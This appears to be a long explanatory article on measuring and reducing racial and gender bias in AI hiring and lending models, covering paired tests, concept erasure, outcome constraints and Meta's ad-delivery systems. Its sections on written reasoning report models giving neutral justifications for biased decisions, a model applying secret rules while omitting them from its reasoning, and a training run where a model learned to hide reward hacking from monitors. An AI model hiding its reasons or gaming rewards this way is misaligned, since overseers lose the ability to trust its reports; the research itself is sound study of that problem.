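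They found 52 effects that passed every step, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6. In hiring, most were between 3 and 5 points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured a minority, the same direction Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés. The 52 effects overlap a good deal because the program often tested several ways of signalling one attribute.

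A third of the 95% confidence intervals for these effects include zero, but the intervals are probably too wide. The researchers calculated them with a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing.

### One debt ratio, two descriptions

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two copies of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either answer. Both answers discussed the same debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments), but the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application and decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the other copy.

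In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and asked to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income "appears inconsistent" with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved him.

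Either answer would look reasonable on its own, since a loan officer might question a janitor's six-figure income or accept it. Someone would have to compare the two answers to see the inconsistency, and a real lender has just one.

A single pair is still weak evidence, since Claude might have decided two identical applications differently, but the totals are more convincing. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

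That 12.4% doesn't necessarily mean the model was hiding something. In these experiments, 5% to 20% of pairs typically differed. At 20%, 500 pairs would have differed here, about 400 of them by chance. A fully candid model might not have cited religion in those 400.

This explanation fails for the change in ethnicity, which shifted the approval rate by 6 percentage points over 1,490 applications, or about 89 approvals. If no more than a fifth of the pairs differed, that is at least 30% of the pairs that did. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of cases.

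### How often the models did cite an influence

Reading the reasoning would have revealed most of the influences the program found. Arcuschin and colleagues count 99 attributes that had significant effects on QwQ-32B's loan decisions, and they excluded 96 of them because its reasoning cited them. Another table in the paper lists 71 exclusions, but by that count the reasoning still cited about 96% of the attributes that affected the decisions.

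The excluded effects were often much larger than the 52 that remained. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every case where the decision changed.

These counts are less reassuring for protected attributes. Many of the attributes models cited, such as seniority and years of experience, are ones any recruiter would expect to read about. For race and religion, the results depended on the model and on how the application signalled the attribute. The researchers excluded the religion result for all six models other than Claude because those models cited religion too often. GPT-4.1 cited race often enough to be excluded under one way of signalling race, but not under three others.

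How often models cited an applicant's English also depended on the task. In hiring, better English raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. In lending, better English raised approvals by 2 to 5 points in three models, and Gemma 3 12B cited it in only 1% of cases. Models may be more likely to cite a reason that sounds acceptable, and requiring good English is normal for a job but odd for a loan.

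A model can also mention an attribute without acknowledging its influence. Grok commented on applicants' demographics far more than the other models did, sometimes dismissing them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers' definition counts such a dismissal as citing the attribute, so the test would exclude a model that called religion irrelevant even while religion was changing its decisions. An employer who tells a model to ignore race may get many such statements, but they don't prove that the model complied.

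The citation check makes mistakes. On 100 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels 84% of the time, and it tended to find citations where they saw none. To test the whole method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret rules, such as favouring one gender, and told it to keep them out of its reasoning. The program detected 34 of 40 secret rules. In those 34 cases, the model applied the rule while mostly keeping it out of its written reasoning.

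The program can't find an attribute that nobody proposes. It can also miss a model that cites a proxy instead of the attribute. An employer who searches the reasoning for the word "race" would have the same problem.

### Reasoning after an instruction to ignore race

The prompt for the admissions task asked the model to consider all relevant factors and did not forbid any. Karvonen and Marks's experiment is closer to the employer's situation because all their prompts told the model not to discriminate. They found that when models wrote reasoning before a biased decision, the models consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications. These models wrote only briefly, so they might have left race out for lack of space. But Arcuschin and colleagues allowed answers of up to 6,000 *tokens*, or several thousand words, and their models also left out influences.

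Training a model to reason at length might make it more candid. James Chua and Owain Evans tested this in 2025 with artificial hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Models trained to reason acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reached a less optimistic conclusion.

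Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage for a reasoning model on loan applications. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a conventional model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97% of the attributes that affected its decisions. A hint is an unusual sentence that a model can easily mention, whereas a name or religion is an ordinary part of an application. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one task.

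### Penalising what a model writes

A developer might try to enforce a ban by lowering the model's score in training whenever its reasoning mentions race. An accident at Google shows the risk. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

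Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

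Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, after the 26% increase, 1,260 at the end. The number it took silently would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model's behaviour got worse.

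In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But the run was small, was not part of any production model's training, and involved shortcuts unrelated to race. It suggests only that penalising mentions of something does not necessarily prevent a model from using it. A developer who penalised mentions of race and then saw fewer of them would still need paired tests to learn whether the decisions had changed.

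Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises particular words. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty for straying too far from the model's original outputs. The model learned to hack while writing as if it were solving the problem. The penalty may have favoured text that resembled the original model's honest attempts.

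### Tasks that need written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning remains useful for detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reported that reading the reasoning of a model such as o3-mini can catch reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could be used as the monitor.

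Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They asked developers to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals and publish the results, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI has since done so for GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

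The best argument for relying on a model's written reasoning applies to tasks that the model can't do without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so in a long task it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. To cheat on a difficult coding task, a model may need to find the tests, work out what they check and alter the right file. If it can't do this without writing out a plan, a monitor can read the plan. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors under these conditions.

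A model can usually weigh one attribute in a yes-or-no decision without such a plan. The racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's main tests appeared when the models answered yes or no immediately, so the models could weigh race without writing out any reasoning. A small influence also matters mostly in borderline cases, where the application already contains respectable reasons for either answer.

Even when a decision requires written work, that work may leave out part of what affected the answer. A model might have to write out the arithmetic of a loan's repayments, get it right for every applicant and then judge the result more leniently for one group. An employer or lender has good grounds to investigate if a model's reasoning gives race as a reason for refusing someone, but they still need to run a paired test if the reasoning doesn't mention race.

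## Erasing the attribute from data or from the model

If a model can weigh race without writing it down, an employer may prefer a model that has no information about race. Deleting the race column or the applicant's name isn't enough, because the rest of the file still reveals race. A stricter input ban tries to remove that information, either from the columns of the data or from the numbers a model computes as it reads.

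### Finding the values that reveal a group

A lender that wants to remove the attribute from its data must first decide which columns reveal too much about it. Correlation, the obvious measure, averages over all applicants, so it can miss a column that is harmless for most of them but reveals the group membership of the few who have a particular value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such values. The test divides a column into ranges, such as income deciles, and calculates the share of people in each range who belong to the group. If any share reaches a threshold T, the test flags the column.

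Using the same threshold for every group would be uneven. Suppose the lender flags any range where 95% of people belong to the group. If the group makes up half of all applicants, a range reaches 95% when its values are 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. If the group makes up only 3%, they must be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the *Bayes factor* B, and uses Bayes' rule to convert it into a threshold for each group:

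T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. In the loan example, π is 0.5 for group B, and 80% of the people with prepaid phones belong to that group. With a Bayes factor of 3, the threshold is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the test flags the phone question. With a Bayes factor of 19 the threshold is 0.95, and the question passes.

The test does find local concentrations of a group that correlation misses. In one simulation, Sharma concentrated a group that made up 20% of the population in one part of a column's range. The correlation between the column and the group was only 0.02, but the highest share in any range was 0.78.

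The result depends heavily on B, which Sharma lets the lender choose. One suggestion is to use columns that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could then set B just high enough to keep every column it wants. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test also requires the lender to know who belongs to each group. American lenders often estimate race from surname and address, and these estimates pull the measured shares towards the average. In Sharma's example, a range with a true share of 95% is measured as 86%. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold, but the correction assumes that errors in the estimates don't vary with the column under test. That assumption fails for ZIP code, the best-known proxy, because the estimates depend on where people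 live.

### Adjusting a column

Lenders usually drop a column once they identify it as a proxy. Sharma suggests keeping the column and adding a correction to each applicant's value. A second model calculates the correction from the applicant's other columns. It is trained to lower the largest share that any group makes up in any range of values, while keeping the corrections small. The model needs people's group membership during training but not afterwards.

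Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The group was people who gave their race as "some other race alone", 11.7% of the sample. With a Bayes factor of 3, the threshold was 28%. Among people without a high-school diploma, the group's share was at least 29% after allowing for sampling error, so the test flagged schooling as a proxy.

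Dropping the schooling column lowered the model's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. One version of the adjustment lowered the highest share from 0.29 to 0.16 and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy lost by dropping the column. Adding enough random noise to lower the share to 0.20 lost all of that accuracy.

However, as Sharma acknowledges, several columns can each pass the test but together reveal the group. Suppose the loan form has three questions like the one about prepaid phones, with answers unrelated to one another within each group. With a Bayes factor of 19, each question passes because its highest share is 80%. But an applicant who gives the answer typical of group B to all three has a 98.5% chance of belonging to it (odds of 4 × 4 × 4 to 1).

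The adjusted value is the original value plus a correction, and the lending model also receives the columns that determine the correction. A flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it. The full set of columns therefore contains as much information about the group as before, even though the adjusted column reveals less by itself.

### Moving a model's internal states

A language model turns each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers and revises that list in each of its layers, so it has no schooling column to adjust. In a small model such as Gemma 2B, the list has 2,048 numbers, and you can think of them as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Texts about Black people and texts about white people produce points with different averages, and the line from one average to the other gives a direction that tracks race.

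Karvonen and Marks used such directions after anti-bias instructions had failed to remove the racial gaps in their résumé tests. Their method, *affine concept editing*, has four steps:

1. Run invented scenarios about Black and white people through the model, and average the internal states for each group in each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
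3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every state to the midpoint along u and leave the other directions alone.

If v is a state and ⟨v, u⟩ is its position along u, the edited state is

v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

If the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so the edit moves a state at 5.5 down to 4 and a state at 1 up to 4. Karvonen and Marks did this at every token and in every layer, and did the same for gender.

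In the prompts with real company details, gaps had reached about 12 percentage points. After the edit, the remaining bias was usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. The same edit reduced the gap between candidates from historically Black and mostly white colleges.

To check for damage, they tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by only 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B's by about 0.5. The Gemma-3 models dropped more, with the 27-billion-parameter version losing 1.1 points and the 12-billion version losing 3.7, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

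When Karvonen and Marks set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. When they used the midpoint, the average acceptance rate in prompts that had shown no bias changed by at most 1.8%. Neither this figure nor the exam score measures whether an edited model still picks the best candidates, which an employer would need to know before using it.

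Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched Gemma 2B for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions in one layer. They chose the directions so that replacing that part of the model's representation of one applicant with the same part from another would affect the decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. In university admissions, the best subspace matched the effect of a name swap 85% of the time. They then replaced that part of every applicant's representation with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell by 57% in admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and by 38% in hiring.

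The subspace they found for admissions also worked for hiring. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias, but replacing the entire state with an average worked about as well, so targeting the race subspace added little. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

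No experiment has isolated why the two studies' results differ. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models and edited only the last token in a single layer. The applicant's name was still present in the states of earlier tokens, where later layers could read it. Karvonen and Marks's edits left no such gap, which may be why they carried over better to new prompts.

### What linear erasure guarantees

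Reducing bias on tested prompts does not guarantee a reduction on other prompts. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, introduced a method of the same name that offers a mathematical guarantee. The method changes the model's internal states as little as possible while making the average state identical for both groups.

This works against every *linear* classifier, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If the averages are identical, every such sum has the same average in both groups. Under the usual ways of scoring predictions in training, no linear classifier can then do better than giving everyone the same score. Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks this guarantee because they rescale the direction. The rescaled direction generally isn't quite the line between the two averages, so some difference between the averages remains.

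Two groups can have identical averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each state has two numbers. Half of group A is at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of group B is at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every member of A and −1 for every member of B. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two groups of two points each, which a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE. Neural networks can easily learn such boundaries.

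### Recovering the attribute afterwards

Researchers knew before LEACE that erasure could look complete when it wasn't. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets. At the same time, they trained an "adversary" to guess the author's race from the network's internal states, and trained the main network to make the adversary fail. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. (The race labels were themselves estimates from dialect and location.)

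The adversary's accuracy ended at 49.0%, which looked like complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished states. It identified race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in training. For a network that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, the figure was 63.1%. The adversarial training had removed some of the information, since a new classifier reached 64.5% on the sentiment network and 71.5% on the mention network when they were trained without an adversary. But the main network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, so that adversary's failure was little evidence of what a new one could do.

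Recent tests of LEACE found much more left over. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied it to the internal states of four image models that had processed photographs of celebrities' faces. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones and then tried to recover them, with these results on the scale where 0.5 is guessing:

| Classifier | Score after erasure |
|---|---|
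| Linear, on the data used to fit the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, on new faces | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new faces | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The score of exactly 0.5 follows from the mathematics, so an auditor who sees it learns only that the developer ran the procedure correctly. The neural network's score shows that most of the information was still there.

*MANCE* (2026) reports a figure that looks smaller for one of the same image models. After LEACE, non-linear classifiers recovered 40 facial attributes with an average accuracy about 6 percentage points above chance. Much of the difference is probably due to the use of different measures. If only 10% of people have an attribute, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, which leaves other classifiers little room to do better.

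Some erasure methods make the attribute easier to recover. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a variant that uses each person's true group when changing their state, and warns that this can increase the information available to a non-linear classifier. He et al. found such an increase with a method proposed for protecting medical images, which also uses people's true attributes.

Developers have also built erasers meant to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that recovery becomes steadily harder as its method keeps fewer dimensions of the state, but this also leaves less room for other information. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) preserves more of that other information. It trains one network to compress each state into a new list of numbers, and a second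 to rebuild the original state from that list and the person's group. A penalty discourages any statistical link between the list and the group. Because the second network receives the group separately, the list needs to hold only the rest of the information.

They tested it on short online biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession from 28 options. With states from the language model BERT, new classifiers recovered gender about 56% of the time, which the researchers treat as roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. The strongest earlier method reached 56% to 61% profession accuracy at the same level of erasure. With LLaMA, profession accuracy was about 81%, but classifiers recovered gender 63% of the time.

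Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases the group completely if the rebuilding is perfect and the new list is statistically independent of the group. The proof also assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the group, which is unrealistic for gender and profession, and even less realistic for race and income. Their simulations suggest that small departures from this assumption do little damage. They say that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and that insufficient erasure can create a false sense of protection.

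### Losing legitimate information

When the group and the outcome are related, erasing the group also damages information about the outcome. In the loan example, suppose a linear score gives every applicant who will repay 0.7 and every applicant who will default 0.2. Group A, where 60% repay, averages 0.5, and group B, where 40% repay, averages 0.4. LEACE removes this difference, because it makes every linear score average the same in both groups. The lender could keep the 0.5 gap between those who will repay and those who will default by lowering group A's scores to 0.6 and 0.1. Both groups would then average 0.4, but an applicant from group A would score 0.1 lower than an equally reliable applicant from group B.

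He and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the attribute and the outcome are related, no state can simultaneously satisfy LEACE's condition, predict the outcome linearly, and contain no linear information about the attribute among people with the same outcome.

They measured how much erasure hurts diagnosis on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The models had to detect a collapsed lung after LEACE erased whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. LEACE lowered a linear model's diagnostic score from 0.907 to 0.731. It also didn't hide the tube very well. Given two patients with the same diagnosis, only one of whom had a tube, a classifier picked the one with the tube about 77% of the time, down from 87% before erasure. The erasure mainly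 hurt simple models, since a neural network's diagnostic score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

Erasing only the difference between patients with the same diagnosis worked better, bringing the linear model back up to 0.865 while leaving the tube no easier to detect than after ordinary LEACE. This method resembles the input accountability test of Bartlett and colleagues, which also permits whatever the target explains, and it has the same weakness. If the outcome reflects discrimination, as the cost of care did for Black patients, the eraser will preserve that discrimination. The benefit also depends on a strong link between the attribute and the task. Most of the facial attribute pairs were only weakly linked, and He and colleagues could not statistically confirm the improvement across the full set.

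### Access to the model

All these methods for models require reading and changing the model's internal states. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could edit only the four *open-weight* models in their study, which anyone can download. Nguyen and Tan chose open-weight models for the same reason. An employer that uses a closed model has to ask the developer to make the edit and trust that it has done so.

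To verify the erasure, an auditor trains new classifiers to recover the protected attribute from the edited states, which requires both the states and attribute labels for the people they describe. Even if those classifiers fail, a better one might still succeed. The developer needs the same kind of labels to build the eraser, so an organisation that refuses to collect data on race can't use its own records to build or verify one. An employer without access to the model's internal states can still run paired tests on its own applications. These tests show whether the edit changed the decisions, but not how much the model can still infer about race.

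## What happens when outcomes are constrained

A lender that can't keep race out of its model can still limit the racial gap in its decisions. But it has to choose which measure to hold equal across racial groups, and the usual measures conflict.

### Measuring the gap

A common measure in lending audits is the *adverse impact ratio*. Coots and colleagues define it as the protected group's rate for a decision divided by a reference group's rate. In the example where the lender made errors at the same rate in both groups, it approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B, so the ratio is

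48 / 62 = 0.77

Under the *four-fifths rule*, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. This lender falls just short, but would pass if it approved 16 more of the 1,000 applicants in group B.

The ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 94% of another has a ratio of 0.96, although it refuses the second group three times as often. An employer that hires 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of only 0.5. Limiting the difference in rates to two percentage points would reverse both results, so the lender would fail and the employer would pass.

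The ratio also doesn't measure whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Coots and colleagues point out that a low approval rate may reflect lower creditworthiness. Auditors sometimes respond by adjusting for applicants' risk factors. But if a model excludes race, an audit that adjusts for everything the model used will correctly show that race had no further effect, however many proxies for race it used.

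### Why the measures conflict

Limits on error rates do take repayment into account, and so does calibration. For a yes-or-no decision, calibration means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. The lender in the example approved 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. Its approved applicants nevertheless repaid at different rates, and a short formula shows why:

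odds of repayment among approved applicants = odds in the whole group × (share of repayers approved / share of defaulters approved)

The fraction in brackets is 90/20, or 4.5, for both groups. Group A starts with odds of 600 to 400, or 1.5, so the odds among its approved applicants are 6.75, and 87% of them repay. Group B starts with odds of 400 to 600, or 0.67, so the odds among its approved applicants are 3, and 75% repay. If the groups have different starting odds but the same error rates, the repayment rates among their approved applicants have to differ.

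The lender could fix this by being stricter with group B. For 87% of the people it approves in group B to repay, while still approving 90% of the group's repayers, it would have to limit approvals to 9% of the group's defaulters, compared with 20% in group A. It would then approve 41% of group B, and the adverse impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the lender instead equalized approval rates by approving 620 people in group B, at least 220 of them would default, because only 400 people in the group would repay.

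Better predictions don't solve this. A lender that predicted every repayment perfectly would make no errors, and everyone it approved would repay. But it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which fails the four-fifths rule. A lender that approves anyone at all can satisfy all three constraints exactly only if the groups repay at the same rate.

Defenders of outcome constraints can answer that this is a reason to choose a measure that suits the purpose. A regulator who worries about reliable applicants being refused can limit how much the rate of those refusals differs between groups, and let the other measures vary. Most practical limits also allow some difference between groups, as the four-fifths rule does.

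### Equal rates by recognising the group

Suppose an income question leaves group B's average score 0.06 below group A's, and the lender wants to close the gap without giving the model anyone's group. The application form also records whether someone has a prepaid phone, which 20% of group A and 80% of group B do. Adding 0.10 to the score of everyone who has one raises group A's average by 0.02 and group B's by 0.08, which closes the gap. Within each group, having a prepaid phone is unrelated to repayment, so the bonus works only because the phone serves as a proxy for membership in group B.

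*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* proved that using a different cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to meet a limit on the gap in decision rates between groups. A model without the group column can come close to this by inferring group membership from the other columns.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) that neural networks learn to do this in practice. They trained networks to predict a trait, such as whether the person was smiling, from photographs of celebrities. Training penalized the squared difference between two groups' average outputs, weighted by a number λ. They did this for 72 pairs of a predicted trait and a protected attribute, with twelve values of λ for each pair. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from each network's last layer.

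In 71 of the 72 pairs, recovery tended to become more accurate as λ increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For example, when the networks predicted whether the data set labelled a person "attractive" and sex was the protected attribute, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 90% to 98%. Changing some training labels to equalise the groups, instead of adding a penalty, had a similar effect.

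Recovering the protected attribute shows only that the information is available. So Lohaus and colleagues also built a network that uses the attribute openly. Its final score is a weighted sum of two outputs, one for the trait and one for the protected attribute. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. They could also identify people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted if their apparent race or sex had been different.

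Meeting an outcome constraint can therefore break an input ban. A penalised network complies with a ban on receiving race as an input, but it may break a ban on weighing race, and a tighter limit makes this more likely. This is the technical basis for the legal objection that outcome rules force race-conscious decisions.

The result has limits. A face shows a person's sex far more plainly than a loan file shows race, and sex could be identified from even the unconstrained network about 90% of the time. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same behaviour from methods that train a network to hide the attribute, although those methods usually lose more accuracy. A lender can also narrow a gap between groups without identifying who belongs to which, for instance by dropping the prepaid phone question if prepaid phones have been counting against applicants.

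### Meta's input ban

Facebook (now Meta) has tried both kinds of rule on its advertising. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as current customers, and finds other users who resemble them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018, and in a settlement the next year Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and employment advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not consider a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school or ZIP code. The input ban was fairly thorough, since it included some obvious proxies.

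Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the old and new tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. The results for age were similar.

They also acted as an employer seeking people similar to its staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The new tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% men, compared with 54% for a list of random Americans. The evidence on race is weaker. An audience built from Black voters in North Carolina included an estimated 62% of a large list of Black voters and 12% of a similar list of white voters. The researchers didn't know the race of most people in the audience, and they call this result only suggestive.

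Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool could use none of the listed fields and still pick out women, because sex can be inferred from online behaviour.

Facebook also chose which members of an audience saw each advertisement, and the ban on the audience tool didn't cover that step. When the researchers used a roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people shown an advertisement for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown one for artificial intelligence jobs were men. Estimates of who will find an advertisement relevant are one cause of such skews. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) explain in *Into the Unknown* that competition is another. They cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which advertisements for science and technology jobs reached fewer women because women were more expensive to reach. An input ban can't remove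 that cause, because the price differs even if no model weighs anyone's sex.

### Meta's outcome constraint

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled at the same time. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing, paid the maximum penalty at the time, $115,054, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's January 2023 launch for housing and a plan to extend it to employment and credit.

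The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the *eligible audience*, meaning the recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. It counts *impressions*, or the number of times the advertisement appears on someone's screen. For sex, and separately for estimated race, the gap is

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

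Advertisements compete for each space in an auction, and Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf. The system raises or lowers the bid for each viewer to bring the shares closer together. It doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex, only a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the gap between the shares. To work, it presumably has to learn which summaries go with which groups, much as Lohaus's networks did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic attributes directly.

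The settlement requires only a set share of advertisements to meet the limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met all its targets from May to August 2024. Among housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, 85.5% had a race variance of at most 10%, compared with the required 81.0%. In Guidehouse's first report, published in 2023, the share was 77.2% and the requirement was 72.2%. But Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it. Guidehouse calculates these shares from totals that Meta supplies and doesn't run test advertisements.

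Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran 36 pairs of advertisements. The two in each pair were identical, except that one was labelled as housing, which switches the system on. The researchers used six advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They avoided real housing advertisements because Meta may reject those that lack the label. Each advertisement ran for a day on a $20 budget, to audiences the researchers had balanced by race and sex using North Carolina voter records.

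The system reduced the gaps. In all 18 pairs, race variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Sex variance was already mostly below 5%. However, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

Without the system, the advertisement for the hair product went mostly to Black users and women. Fewer Black users and fewer women saw it with the system, because the limit applies to any skew, whichever group benefits. In four of the six comparisons for this advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Missing a hair advertisement does little harm, but fewer Black users would also see a housing advertisement if they made up a larger share of its viewers than of the eligible audience.

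Meta's voluntary extension to employment and credit advertisements seems weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. The figure was 55% to 60% with an employment or credit label, close to the 60% to 65% without any label.

Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that had the system on. This makes the system look closer to its target, though they got nearly the same shares from the number of voters in each group whom Meta could match to accounts. The two copies also had to go to different people so that they didn't compete with each other, and rival advertisers may have bid more for one audience than the other.

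A defender of the system could argue that equal access is worth a 12% increase in cost, but Imana and colleagues found a cheaper way to limit the gap. They divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than Meta's system did. But it uses race and sex openly, so it breaks the input ban more plainly than Meta's system does. US advertisers can't target housing, credit or employment advertisements this way themselves, so Meta would have to do it for them.

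Court oversight was set to run through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke, whose paper appeared that summer, describe the system as still in operation. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since oversight ended.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender may be able to narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose one model refuses applicants who have missed a phone bill and approves the rest. In both groups, it approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. Another model approves only applicants who have been in their job for a long time. It approves 80% of repayers and 45% of defaulters in group A, and 55% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B.

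| Model | Correct decisions | Approved in A | Approved in B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed phone bills | 70% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Time in job | 70% | 66% | 34% | 0.52 |

A lender that compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. In a search for a *less discriminatory alternative*, it also compares the gap between groups. The lender trains many models with different inputs, settings and penalties, and discards those that are clearly less accurate than the best. From the rest, it chooses the one with the smallest gap. The lender needs to know people's groups to measure the gap, but the chosen model doesn't need that information to score applicants.

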